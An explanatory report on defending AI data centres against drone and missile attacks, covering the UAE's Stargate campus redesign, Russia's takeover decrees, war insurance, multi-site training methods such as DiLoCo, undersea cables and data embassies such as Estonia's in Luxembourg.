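A company can make its data centre harder to damage, but it can't defend the country around it. A government can station air defences nearby. Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* describes a typical data centre as guarded against intruders but not against drones or missiles. In 2026 the United Arab Emirates began redesigning a huge AI campus with air attack in mind, and Russia threatened to take control of infrastructure whose owners failed to protect it.

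### The UAE campus

The UAE and the United States announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, on a site of 10 square miles (26 square kilometres). The UAE agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other American technology. G42, an AI company that the UAE's national security adviser controls, leads the project. IEEE ComSoc's *OpenAI partners with G42 to build giant data center* (2025) reported that G42 would pay for the buildings, while OpenAI and Oracle would operate the data centre.

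The first phase, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt cluster costing $30 billion. If the other four gigawatts cost the same per gigawatt, the whole campus would cost about $150 billion. Goldman gives $500 billion for Stargate UAE, which appears to be the sum announced for the separate Stargate programme in the United States.

In April 2026 Iran's armed forces released a video warning that Stargate UAE was a potential target, with a map of its supposed location. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. The base's air defences may help protect the Stargate campus, but weapons aimed at the base could also hit the campus.

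Emirati officials began reviewing their plans soon after Iran's first attacks. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026), a Reuters report from 11 September, cites four people who expected the campus to become a network of data centres across the country. Construction of the first phase would continue, with some changes to protect it from air attack, and the rest would probably be built elsewhere. The redesign includes interceptors and jamming equipment. Officials were also considering underground buildings, and the new plan was likely to add blast-resistant concrete and extra power and cooling. Reuters could not determine how close the plan was to completion, or how it would affect costs and timing.

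G42 told Reuters that work was progressing as planned and that it continually reviewed the details against security and resilience standards. This is consistent with the report, because the first phase could stay on schedule while officials redesigned the rest. On 26 October, EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026) still described a single 5-gigawatt campus whose first 200 megawatts would start operating in 2026. The redesign looks likely, but the report relies on anonymous sources and G42 has not confirmed it.

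### Walls, separation and depth

The simplest barriers are nets and metal frames, which can stop a small drone or set it off before it reaches the building. The Record's *Russian data centers face new security requirements amid Ukraine's drone threats* (2026) says Russia reportedly began putting up frames for nets around electrical equipment in Moscow in August, including at a major substation. Russia has also tried metal barriers and smoke screens. In a leaked document, the oil company Rosneft acknowledged that many such defences could not guarantee safety from explosions or debris.

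Blast-resistant concrete protects against fragments and nearby explosions, and perhaps against a direct hit by a drone with a small warhead. A large missile could still break through. The walls also need openings for people, cables and cooling pipes.

Nobody has published the cost of these measures for the UAE. The machines cost $30 billion per gigawatt, or $30 million per megawatt, so if protection cost $1 million per megawatt, it would add about 3%.

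Separating the halls limits how much one hit can destroy. At the same rate, the first 200 megawatts are worth about $6 billion. If they occupied four equal halls, a fire confined to one hall instead of spreading to all four would destroy at most $1.5 billion of that. The owner would need more land and cable, and an enemy with enough weapons could still attack every hall.

Some of the most useful changes may be fairly ordinary. Much of the harm to Amazon's buildings came from fire, water and firefighters shutting off the power. Separate electrical supplies would let a fire crew cut power to one hall and leave the others running, and better drainage would keep water away from the racks.

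Putting servers underground protects them from nearly all drones and many missiles. The United States, China and Europe have data centres in disused mines, Cold War bunkers and caves. The UAE is mostly flat desert, but officials are considering its mountains for facilities that hold the most sensitive data, such as the armed forces'. These mountains run through Ras Al Khaimah and Fujairah, in the north and north-east. Parts of that area are closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is, so facilities there would have less warning of an attack.

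The plans for Dubai's new main airport may also include some underground facilities, according to *UAE infrastructure moves underground* (Warner, 2026).

### Cooling, power and fibre

A buried data centre still has to get rid of its heat. Nearly all the electricity that servers use becomes heat, so a 1-gigawatt cluster needs surface equipment that can release about a gigawatt into the air or water. Walls can shield that equipment from fragments but can't enclose it completely.

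Spare units help if the operator keeps them apart. A site that needs 20 cooling units and has 24 can lose any four and keep running. If it loses a fifth, it has to shut down some of its servers. The head of the hosting company RUVDS told the newspaper Kommersant that some Russian data centres have started by strengthening the defences around their external engineering equipment.

The power supply is harder to protect, because much of it lies outside the owner's fence. Reuters' *Russian drones swarm smaller Ukrainian power stations, data shows* (2026) reports, using data from the Centre for Information Resilience, a London-based research group, that Russia is increasingly attacking small substations. Much higher drone production allowed Russia to disrupt Ukraine's grid more than ever last winter.

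Generators can cover a power cut, but a 1-gigawatt site would burn about 6 million litres of diesel a day, or around 170 large tanker loads. This assumes that each litre yields roughly 4 kilowatt-hours of electricity. Running only the most important tenth of the site would take about 17 loads a day, which is more realistic in a war. Generators are therefore better suited to saving work in progress and keeping essential services going than to continuing a large training run.

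An operator can bury its fibre-optic cables and bring them in by several routes, so that one explosion doesn't cut them all. It can't do much to protect cables beyond the site, including the undersea cables that Iran has threatened.

### Jamming and interception

Jamming drowns out the radio or satellite-navigation signals that many drones use. A jammer needs no ammunition and can affect several drones at once. It does little against drones that can fly without those signals or against most ballistic missiles. It can also disrupt nearby aircraft and phones.

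Guns and small interceptor drones can shoot down slow attack drones at short range, but they need sensors to find the target and crews on duty day and night. Stopping a ballistic missile takes a system such as the American Patriot. Few countries make such systems, and threatened cities need them too. A government that spreads its data centres across the country also has to spread these defences, or leave some sites without them.

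No defence stops everything. If each of 20 drones has a 90% chance of being shot down, independently of the others, two will get through on average, and the chance of stopping all 20 is about 12%. At 99% per drone, the chance of stopping them all rises to 82%. More drones could get through in a real attack, because a large group can overwhelm the crews. Debris from intercepted drones is also dangerous, so the defenders need to intercept them before they are over the buildings.

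Philip Wray, head of property at the insurer MSIG USA, doubts that data centres can be hardened much against bombs and drones. He told Goldman that they are in effect giant warehouses full of very expensive equipment. Daniel Benaim, a former American diplomat now at the Middle East Institute, told Reuters that hardening critical infrastructure was "vitally necessary", and that every country in the region would look for ways to reduce the risk.

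Wray is right that no affordable building could withstand every weapon, and it is difficult to strengthen an existing one. But protection can still reduce losses. Suppose air defences let two of the 20 drones through, and the walls withstand half of all hits. On average, one drone would then do serious damage, compared with 20 at a site with neither protection. Separate halls would limit the damage from that one. Benaim's argument is therefore stronger for a new site in a threatened country, though this comparison doesn't address whether strong defences could make a conflict more likely.

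### The cost of attack and defence

Joe Dominguez, chief executive of the American power company Constellation, asked at an Axios event who would insure a $20 billion facility in the Middle East that a $5,000 drone could destroy. His question was rhetorical, as a long-range attack drone like Iran's Shahed probably costs tens of thousands of dollars, and one is more likely to disable a building than destroy a whole campus.

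The table compares two ways to stop 100 drones, assuming one shot at each. It assumes an attack drone costs $35,000, an interceptor drone $5,000 and a Patriot missile $4 million. These round numbers are in line with common public estimates, but actual prices vary.

| Interceptor | Cost of firing at 100 drones | Compared with the attacker's $3.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Interceptor drone | $500,000 | One-seventh |
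| Patriot missile | $400 million | 114 times |

A defender who relied on Patriots would spend far more than the attacker and might run out of missiles. With interceptor drones, the defender would spend less than the attacker, at least before paying for crews and sensors.

An interceptor can be worth firing even if it costs much more than the drone, because its value depends on the damage it prevents. Suppose a drone has a 50% chance of hitting the data centre if nobody fires, and a $4 million missile has an 80% chance of stopping it. Firing then prevents, on average, 40% of the damage from a hit, so the missile is worth its price if a hit would cost more than $10 million. An AI rack draws at least 100 kilowatts, which at the UAE's cost per megawatt makes its share of the site worth about $3 million, so firing is justified if a hit would destroy four racks.

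A Patriot crew still has good reasons not to fire. The next weapon might be a ballistic missile that only a Patriot can stop, or a hospital might need the battery's protection more than the data centre does.

Whether to build permanent defences depends mostly on how likely an attack is. Suppose radars, crews and interceptors cost $300 million over five years and would halve the $3 billion of damage an attack would cause. They would save $1.5 billion in an attack, so they are worth buying if the chance of one over the five years is above 20%. A chance that high looks plausible in the Gulf, where drones damaged both of Amazon's regions within two days. At a site in a peaceful country with a one-in-a-thousand chance of attack, the expected saving would be only $1.5 million.

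These sums include only property damage. Banks and hospitals can lose a great deal when a data centre stops, but the centre's owner doesn't bear most of that loss. An owner who considers only its own costs will therefore spend too little on protection, which is one argument for governments to pay part of the cost or set minimum standards.

### Who may shoot down a drone

Private owners can put up walls and nets, but most countries restrict the use of weapons and jammers. Ukraine has gone further than most in sharing air defence with companies. In November 2025 its government began a trial that lets operators of critical infrastructure form their own air defence groups under air force command. The groups add crews without taking soldiers from the front, and central command reduces the risk of shooting at friendly aircraft.

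In the United States, federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so a company that shot one down could be committing a crime. Another law bans private jamming. Congress has given certain federal agencies the power to stop dangerous drones, and at the end of 2025 it extended it to trained state and local police, but not to private owners. A data-centre company can still watch for drones, call the authorities and strengthen its buildings.

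That may be enough for a stray hobby drone, but it would do little against a military attack. Axios notes that earlier drone scares showed American suburbs were poorly prepared. Nearly 3,000 new data centres were under construction or planned across the country in late 2025, far too many for each to have its own air defences.

### Russia's decree

Russia has tried to make owners do more by threatening their control of the business. On 24 August President Vladimir Putin signed Decree No. 604, which lets the government place critical infrastructure under temporary management. Meduza's *Putin signs decree allowing state takeover of Russian infrastructure* (2026) lists four grounds:

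- failing to take steps to secure the site
- breaking official security requirements
- endangering the site's normal operation, including through ineffective measures against drones
- failing to restore the site after an attack.

The federal property agency becomes the manager unless the government chooses someone else. According to The Insider's *Putin authorizes the seizure of corporate assets* (2026), the manager can't sell the property, but the decree doesn't limit how long the manager can control it. The decree covers communications facilities and anything else the authorities consider especially important. The Record reports that the new rules are affecting data centres, especially those that host systems for government agencies, banks and major service providers.

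The Kremlin's motives for the decree are not entirely clear. *Putin issues decree opening door to state control of key sites* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, cites Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov as saying that business owners often paid too little attention to protection from drones. The report suggests that the Kremlin may want companies to take on more of the air defence because Russia is too large for the state to protect everything. Abbas Gallyamov, a political analyst and former Putin speechwriter, thinks the decree is aimed at the owners of oil refineries. Some refineries had been hit three to five times, and he said their owners saw little point in spending billions on repairs if drones would strike again the next day.

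The same reasoning could apply to data centres. If an owner expects another attack within months, replacing the servers may be a poor investment even though the country needs them. A threat of takeover could force the owner to rebuild, but it also makes owning a data centre riskier, which may discourage companies from building new ones.

Ukraine hit Yandex's data centre at Sasovo about six weeks after the decree. That was too little time to build serious defences, so the strike is weak evidence of whether the decree will work.

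On 2 November Putin also ordered data centre owners to reserve 10% of their capacity for the state. The digital development minister said the government would use it to support "whitelists", the websites that stay available when the authorities restrict the internet. Meduza's *Putin clears the way for state takeovers of noncompliant data centers* (2026) reports that a decree published on 7 December lets the state take temporary control of centres that don't comply. The reservation requirement could leave companies with less spare capacity to recover from an attack, since the state may need its share at the same time.

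Deputy Prime Minister Denis Manturov said the August decree did not imply nationalisation and that the government would use it only in selected cases. Meduza notes that temporary state control in Russia often leads to nationalisation, so owners have reason to doubt him.

### War insurance

Ordinary property insurance generally excludes war, so owners who want war cover have to buy it separately. Goldman reported in August that data-centre insurance costs were rising steeply and that some owners might not get cover. Joe Macejak of the insurance broker Marsh said that some insurers were uncomfortable with certain risks and that some clients were reconsidering projects. He said that even companies that find insurance can't pass on all of the risk, but he gave no figures for premiums.

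If, for example, a $30 billion site had a 5% chance each year of an attack that caused $3 billion of damage, the average loss would be $150 million a year, or 0.5% of the site's value. An insurer would need to charge a premium higher than that to cover its expenses and the risk that it had underestimated the danger.

The risk of war is also hard to share, because a war can damage every insured site in a region within a week. The insurer then faces a huge bill, with few unaffected customers nearby whose premiums could help pay it. A government can provide insurance when private companies won't, but taxpayers then carry the risk.

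Insurance money doesn't restore lost data or bring replacement chips any sooner. Very large companies can absorb some losses without insurance. Haranas reports that Amazon has committed $220 billion to expanding its infrastructure in 2026, so it can survive the loss of several Gulf buildings. A smaller operator with one uninsured site might go bankrupt.

### Investment in the Gulf

The UAE had expected OpenAI to be the campus's first tenant and eventually take 20% of its capacity, or 1 gigawatt. In September OpenAI had still not signed a lease and the deal appeared to have stalled, according to *The Gulf's AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026), a Wall Street Journal article republished by Hindustan Times. Days earlier OpenAI had told Reuters it was making "good progress" in the UAE.

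OpenAI is still looking for computing capacity. In August it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*). The war is an obvious possible reason for its hesitation in the UAE, but there could be others. In June 2025, long before the first strike, The New Arab reported that the campus agreement was not final and that there were security concerns.

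OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, signed four agreements in Abu Dhabi on 2 November, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments*. Lee (2026) says in *OpenAI expands Abu Dhabi partnerships across energy, government, investment* that the agreements cover energy, investment and public services, and that funds in the region were reportedly discussing whether to join a financing round of $20 billion to $30 billion. The agreements show that OpenAI still wants Emirati customers and money, but not that it is willing to put its machines there.

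Speakers at a forum in June said that major companies "aren't going to walk away" from Gulf investment, according to *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region* (Combs, 2026). But Michael Deng, a technology analyst at Bloomberg, told Axios that the huge bet on the Gulf looked like a poor decision in hindsight. Signed leases would be better evidence than either opinion. If G42 is paying for the buildings as planned, it will bear much of the financial risk until a tenant commits, and the UAE will probably have to pay for the air defences with or without a tenant.

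## Spreading computing across sites and borders

The UAE's plan to turn one AI campus into a network of smaller sites would limit how much computing a single attack could stop. Whether the interrupted work could continue elsewhere depends on the type of work. *AI Infrastructure Sovereignty* (Cruzes, 2026) rates training as hard to move between sites, inference as moderately portable, and batch work, which can wait for a convenient time or place, as easy to move.

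### Stored data and inference

An operator can copy stored data to another continent fairly cheaply, but a distant copy is usually slightly out of date. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* puts the delay in optical fibre at about 5 microseconds per kilometre, so waiting for a site 5,000 km away to confirm each change would add at least 50 milliseconds. That is too slow for many busy systems, so they update the distant copy a little later, and a strike can destroy the last few seconds or minutes of changes. A bank might keep one copy in a nearby zone, so that it loses nothing in an ordinary fire, and another abroad in case of war.

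Developers can also move inference to distant sites, sending the weights there ahead of time. A 750-word answer takes up about 5 kilobytes, so sending 10,000 of them a second needs only 0.4 gigabits a second. An extra 50 milliseconds of delay hardly matters to someone reading a chatbot's reply, though it might matter when AI controls a machine in real time.

The main obstacle is finding spare accelerators. If an attack disables 100 megawatts of accelerators, the developer needs about 100 megawatts free elsewhere to give customers the same service. With less, it can switch some customers to a smaller model, limit each customer's usage, or stop its own experiments to free up accelerators.

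### How much spare capacity to keep

If a company divides its capacity equally among n sites and loses m of them, it loses m/n of the total. To keep serving everyone, it must own n/(n − m) times the capacity its customers need.

| Sites | Share lost with one site | Capacity needed to survive losing one | Capacity needed to survive losing two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 2 times demand | Not possible |
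| 4 | 25% | 1.33 times | 2 times |
| 8 | 12.5% | 1.14 times | 1.33 times |
| 16 | 6.25% | 1.07 times | 1.14 times |

At the UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, a company that needed 1 gigawatt even after losing a site would spend an extra $30 billion if it had two sites, or about $4.3 billion if it had eight. This assumes that small sites cost as much per gigawatt as large ones. The spare chips can do batch work until an emergency.

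The table takes the number of lost sites as given, but it is hard to know how many an enemy will disable in a war. Suppose a company has eight sites, and each has a 10% chance of failing. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing at least four is about 0.5%. Now suppose all eight are in a region with a 12.5% chance of war, and each site has an 80% chance of being disabled if war breaks out. Each site's risk is still 10%, but the chance of losing at least four is now about 12%, roughly 25 times as high.

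Sites that share an electricity grid can lose power together even if nobody attacks them directly, and large AI sites don't always have full backup. Converge Digest's *Microsoft details network silicon and data center architecture* reports that Microsoft's new Atlanta campus relies on a highly dependable grid connection instead of more elaborate backup. This saves money in peacetime but would leave the campus exposed if someone attacked the grid.

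Using several cloud companies doesn't help much if those companies have the same enemy. Iran attacked Amazon's buildings in two countries and threatened 18 American companies by name, so a Gulf business that kept its backup with Microsoft or Google in the same region would still have been at risk. A better test for a backup site is whether one war could plausibly disable both it and the main site.

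### Training at several sites at once

In ordinary training, the developer puts copies of the model on many groups of accelerators. Each group processes a different part of a batch of data and calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how to change each weight to reduce the model's errors. The groups average their gradients and make the same change to every copy before starting the next batch. Each round is called a step, and Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) calculates that training DeepSeek-V3, a large Chinese model, took about 235,000 steps.

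No group of chips can start the next step until the average is ready, so one slow connection can leave every other chip idle. Developers therefore keep the chips close together, but a cluster of more than 100,000 accelerators needs several buildings, according to *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), which describes putting different copies of the model in different buildings. Because the buildings are near one another, this arrangement offers more protection against a fire than against an air attack.

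Sites much further apart can still exchange gradients at every step if they have enough dedicated fibre. Nvidia trained a 340-billion-parameter model on about 3,000 accelerators in two data centres roughly 1,000 km apart, and kept over 96% of the speed it got at a single site. Microsoft has since linked much larger sites in Atlanta and Wisconsin, which GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory* puts roughly 700 miles (1,100 km) apart. Epoch AI estimates that the Atlanta site alone has the computing power of 769,000 H100s. Microsoft's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* says the company deployed 120,000 miles of dedicated fibre for the network and needed a second site because of the land and power available.

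Epoch AI worked out what a much bigger version would require, using the example of a 10-gigawatt training run spread over 23 sites in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fibre. Each link would have to carry 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of MAREA, a major transatlantic cable. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres, and would slow training by at most about 5%. Distance on land is therefore not a serious technical barrier for a rich company. But each training step would still need all 23 sites, so an attack on one would halt the run until engineers regrouped the others.

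### Exchanging updates less often

DiLoCo, short for Distributed Low-Communication, is a training method that Google DeepMind researchers published in 2023. Each of M sites starts with the same weights, θ, and trains its own copy for H steps without contacting the others. Site m then has slightly different weights, θₘ, and sends out the difference, θ − θₘ. The system averages these differences:

Δ = (1/M) × Σ(θ − θₘ)

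It uses Δ to update the shared weights, much as ordinary training uses a gradient, and every site then resumes training from the updated weights.

Suppose each site sends 2 terabytes per exchange, enough for a one-trillion-parameter model, and each step takes 5 seconds. The table shows the bandwidth each site needs for sending if exchanges happen at every step or once every 500 steps. Each site needs the same amount again for receiving.

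| | Every step | Every 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Time between exchanges | 5 seconds | 42 minutes |
| Bandwidth if sending takes the whole interval | 3.2 terabits a second | 6.4 gigabits a second |
| Bandwidth if training pauses and takes 5% longer | 64 terabits a second | 128 gigabits a second |

Exchanging every 500 steps cuts the bandwidth by a factor of 500. A version called Streaming DiLoCo gets close to the lower figures by sending the weights in fragments while training continues. An ordinary 10-gigabit line would be enough for 6.4 gigabits a second.

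The sites' models drift apart between exchanges, which can make the final model slightly worse. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports a small test with two machines. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 34.1 with an exchange at every step to 36.4 with one every 512 steps.

Adding sites can also make training less efficient. Epoch AI calculates from earlier experiments that going from one site to eight has the same effect as cutting training compute by a factor of 1.5. But *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) cites the same experiments as evidence that multi-site training improves with model size and sometimes beats ordinary training. The efficiency loss for the largest models could be small, but developers have not published a test at that scale.

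DiLoCo still makes every site wait for the slowest one. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that removes this wait. A central program called the syncer combines updates from whichever groups are ready and ignores the rest. A group that returns after a long failure copies the current weights and rejoins.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues simulated random failures among 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, which means one failure every 26 seconds across the cluster. When the chips were split into eight separate groups, the cluster spent 88% of its time on useful work, compared with 58% for ordinary training that can regroup around failed chips. Both methods produced models that scored about equally well on tests.

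The design that handles random chip failures should also help against a missile strike, although the two are different. If an attack destroyed one of eight equal sites, the other seven could continue at seven-eighths of the original speed. The developer could also add chips elsewhere during the run, including older types. The main weak point would be the syncer, but it runs on ordinary processors, so keeping a standby copy in another country would be fairly cheap.

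### The largest runs so far

The blog post *Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that a Google team trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits a second. Smaller organisations have trained larger models over the internet, using far fewer chips than a leading developer has.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes a training run that accepted updates from up to 20 participants at a time, each with at least eight Nvidia B200 accelerators. Participants alternated between training for 20 minutes and exchanging updates for 70 seconds, with software compressing the updates by a factor of more than 146. Participants could leave at any time, and the run could continue when they did because about 24 were active on average and it used updates from only about 17. The finished model performed about as well as Llama 2 70B,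 which Meta released in 2023 after training it in the usual way on nearly twice as much text.

Cruz's *Orion-100B* describes a different approach, in which each accelerator holds only part of the model. Macrocosmos, the company behind it, stopped the run after about two days because of the cost, so the run tested the system but did not produce a finished model.

| Run | Parameters | Where it ran | Reported efficiency |
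|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia, 2025 | 340 billion | Two data centres 1,000 km apart | Over 96% of single-site speed |
| Google, 2026 | 12 billion | Four regions of the United States | Over 20 times faster than conventional synchronisation |
| Covenant-72B, 2026 | 72 billion | Up to 20 participants over the internet | 94.5% of time spent computing |
| Orion-100B, 2026 | 100 billion | 48 accelerators in five American data centres | About 65% of the speed of chips in one place |

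The efficiency figures measure different things, so they don't show which method is best. For example, a run can spend 94.5% of its time computing and still need more computing than usual to produce an equally good model.

None of these runs shows that a leading developer could lose a large site and carry on. The Nvidia and Google runs each took place inside one company's network, and Epoch AI estimated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less compute than the largest models. Compute was growing about 20-fold a year for internet runs and about 5-fold for leading ones, but Epoch AI didn't expect internet runs to catch up this decade. *Cross-Facility LLM Pre-training on HPC* (2026) describes an even smaller run across borders, which trained a model with only 0.6 billion parameters on public supercomputers in Finland, the United States and the Netherlands.

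Reinforcement learning, a growing part of training, is easier to spread across sites. The model attempts many problems and learns from the attempts that score well. Producing the attempts is a form of inference, and distant sites can do it with a copy of the model that is a few steps old. In the INTELLECT-2 training run, the machines producing attempts used four times as much compute as those updating the weights. If a leading developer's run had the same ratio, four-fifths of its computing could take place at scattered sites, and losing one would slow the run without stopping it. The remaining fifth, used to update the weights, would still need protection.

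### Cables between the sites

Sites on different continents communicate mostly through undersea cables, which Iran has threatened repeatedly. Iranian security chief Mohsen Rezaei made one such threat in October, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026), an Associated Press report from 11 October. On 21 October, Yadollah Javani of the IRGC said Iran could target seven major internet cables under the Strait of Hormuz if its own infrastructure were attacked.

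Two unnamed Iranian security officials then told Reuters that Iran had detailed plans to attack cables in the Gulf. One added that Iran would try to prevent repairs, according to Al-Monitor's *Iran has detailed plans to hit Gulf undersea cables if war resumes* (2026), which carries the Reuters report. The officials had an obvious reason to make the threat sound credible, and they gave few details.

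Less than 1% of international bandwidth passes through the strait, according to Alan Mauldin of TeleGeography, so cutting those cables would do little to the internet as a whole but could do much more harm inside the Gulf. Ynet's *Iran plans to cut Gulf internet cables and block repairs* (2026) says outages could last for months. Overland routes could carry some of the traffic, and the UAE also has a coast outside the strait.

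The length of an outage depends heavily on whether a repair ship can reach the break. The ship has to stay almost still while it lifts the damaged ends and joins in a new piece of cable. The world has only a few dozen cable ships. In November 2024 two Baltic cables, one between Finland and Germany and one between Sweden and Lithuania, broke within about a day of each other. Crews had repaired both by the end of the month.

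Three cables broke in the Red Sea in February 2024, probably because a cargo ship that Yemen's Houthi forces had attacked dragged its anchor across them. Repairs took months and required permission from rival authorities in Yemen and crews willing to work in a war zone. A repair ship in the Strait of Hormuz could face similar danger, because attacks on shipping there were increasing in October 2026.

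A broken cable often slows traffic without stopping it. When Red Sea cables broke in September 2025, Microsoft sent its cloud traffic by other routes and warned customers of delays. Rerouting works only while the other routes have spare capacity. It also helps less if the cables all come ashore at the same landing station, the building where an undersea cable joins the land network, because damage there can cut several at once.

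If broken cables cut off one of several sites, a training run that exchanges gradients at every step would stop, while one using Google's newer method could continue at the sites still connected. Even if satellite links were too slow for training, they could carry encryption keys and shutdown orders, which are small.

### What dispersal costs

Every extra site needs guards, engineers and an evacuation plan, and its own air defences may not be worth the money. In the previous section's example, defences costing $300 million would save $1.5 billion in an attack. At a site one-eighth the size, the same defences might save less than $190 million, so they would cost more than they saved even if an attack were certain. A dispersed company would have to rely more on walls, on whatever protects the surrounding area, and on each site being a less attractive target.

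DiLoCo normally puts a full copy of the model at every site, which gives thieves more places to steal it from. *FoMoE* (2026) avoids this for models made of specialised parts called experts by storing different experts at different data centres. A thief at one site would get only part of the model, but an attack on that site could destroy the experts stored there unless another site had copies.

Operating in more countries also means complying with more laws. Epoch AI lists differing permits and regulations among the drawbacks of spreading sites out, along with more complicated engineering and more connections that can fail. Outside inspectors would have more places to check. On the other hand, *Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) notes that some valuable training data can't legally leave its location. A developer could train on the data there and send out only the changes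 to the weights, if the law allowed it.

Epoch AI expects companies to keep preferring single large campuses and to divide their computing mainly when they can't get enough power in one place. Dividing it for that reason would also give some protection from attack, but the sites might be in the same country or on the same grid.

### Which countries to use

Large countries can spread sites widely at home. Vogt and Kollars write in a Modern War Institute article that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks. The developer's own government can defend these sites, and no foreign government can close them. But being at home doesn't help if the enemy is nearby. Ukrainian drones, for example, hit three of Yandex's Russian sites. A country as small as Bahrain has no location out of a nearby enemy's range.

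An allied country is less likely than others to seize a site and may help defend it, but it may also be fighting in the same war. Vogt and Kollars warn that Russia could attack or capture AI data centres in northern Europe as part of a larger campaign against NATO. A Finnish company with its backup in Sweden could lose both sites in such a campaign. A backup in Canada, also an ally, would be much further from the fighting.

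A neutral country may be a less likely target, but it has less reason to protect a foreign company's machines and might shut them down to stay out of a war. An enemy may also refuse to treat the country as neutral. The Gulf states' experience suggests that a country can be attacked just for hosting American bases and companies.

Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, shows how difficult the choice can be. Singapore has many undersea cables but little room to build, so American, Chinese and other companies have put data centres in Johor. Vogt and Kollars think China could press Malaysia to deny American companies access to their data centres during a regional war. China might also try to restrict data flowing from Johor to Singapore, which provides logistical support to the American military. They find a direct Chinese attack on Malaysia hard to imagine.

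The Chinese companies in Johor give Beijing a reason not to bomb the area, but also more influence over what happens there. An American developer could lose the use of its accelerators there even if they weren't damaged, and might struggle to move them. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export advanced American AI chips, so its government could delay their removal.

Johor could be a sensible backup for a site in the Gulf, because the two regions are far apart and face different threats. It would be a poor backup for a site in Taiwan, because a war there could both bring Chinese pressure on Malaysia and cut off the supply of new chips. A developer might then lose access to Johor and be unable to replace the accelerators there.

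## Data embassies

A data embassy is a store of data or servers that one state keeps in another, where the host has promised to leave them under the first state's legal control. A backup abroad can survive a war at home, but without such an agreement the host may be able to search it, seize it or stop it from leaving.

Estonia set up the first data embassy. In 2007, a wave of cyberattacks knocked out Estonian banks, newspapers and government websites (Nighat 2026, *Data embassies*). Ten years later, Estonia signed an agreement to keep essential state data in Luxembourg. Euronews (2019) describes the embassy as a room full of servers, kept in case Estonia loses its main ones at home. According to e-Estonia's *Data embassy*, the site can run the most critical public services as well as store backups.

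### What Estonia and Luxembourg agreed

The full text of Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg is in the Chambre des Députés' *Projet de loi portant approbation* (2017), the bill that put it before Luxembourg's parliament. Estonia leases a dedicated space in a data centre from Luxembourg. It owns the servers and software licences, and everything it stores on the servers counts as archives of the Estonian state.

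The room and the archives are exempt from search and seizure, including seizure to enforce a court judgment. The equipment is immune from every form of legal process. No Luxembourg official, whether a judge, a soldier or a police officer, may enter the room without permission from Estonia's representative. The agreement presumes permission in a fire or other emergency that needs immediate action. Estonia may encrypt its communications, and Luxembourg may not censor or restrict them.

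Luxembourg must also protect the room against intrusion and damage, but only as well as it protects itself. According to a memorandum accompanying the bill, the building will meet NATO's physical security standards.

Estonia's agreement with Luxembourg transfers no territory, although Estonia's chief information officer, Siim Sikkut, told Euronews of the data embassy that "it's our territory, our jurisdiction". International and European Union law govern the agreement, supplemented by Luxembourg's law. The agreement gives no immunity to individuals, so Luxembourg could arrest an Estonian technician who had no diplomatic status.

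### Why an ordinary embassy's immunity is not enough

The 1961 Vienna Convention on Diplomatic Relations protects a diplomatic mission's premises, and its archives wherever they are. CCDCOE's *Diplomatic and consular law*, part of an online legal guide from a NATO-accredited cyber defence centre, says this protection includes official correspondence in electronic form, such as an ambassador's emails.

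The convention's rules are harder to apply to a national land register in a rented server hall, because the register isn't a mission's correspondence and diplomats don't work in the hall. Estonia might have argued that the register became part of its embassy's archives once the embassy took charge of a copy. But Laura Kask, a lawyer quoted in Microsoft's *Diplomatic immunity for data*, said that Estonia "didn't want to be the first to go to court" to test this. Professor Walden, another lawyer quoted there, doubted that a state could enforce the rules if the host country refused to treat a server rack like a consulate.

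The two governments therefore wrote their own rules, borrowing heavily from the convention. Luxembourg's memorandum states that the site is not an embassy in law or diplomacy and that the convention does not apply to it. Digital Watch's *Rethinking the digital embassy concept* summarises Jovan Kurbalija's argument that the term is a misnomer, since a protected data vault does not represent a country or negotiate for it. A state that simply rents servers abroad gets no special protection by calling them an embassy.

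### Later arrangements

Other states have copied the idea in quite different forms. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Arrangement | What it covers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Estonia in Luxembourg (2017) | Estonian state data and systems | In force |
| Bahrain's Legislative Decree No. 56 (2018) | Foreign customers' data in Bahraini data centres | In force |
| Monaco in Luxembourg (2021) | A copy of Monaco's government cloud | In force |
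| Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law (2025) | Data and services of foreign governments and companies | Not enacted |
| UAE and India (2026) | "Digital embassies" between the two countries | Under discussion |

Monaco's data embassy is the closest to Estonia's and has similar guarantees. Monaco put a copy of its data abroad partly for geographical reasons. Monaco Voice's *Monaco Fortifies Digital Security with Luxembourg Data Center Partnership* (2023) cites a recommendation to keep main and backup data centres 150 km apart, which is impossible in a country of about 2 square kilometres. The article puts the Luxembourg copy over 1,000 km away, though the straight-line distance is nearer 650 km.

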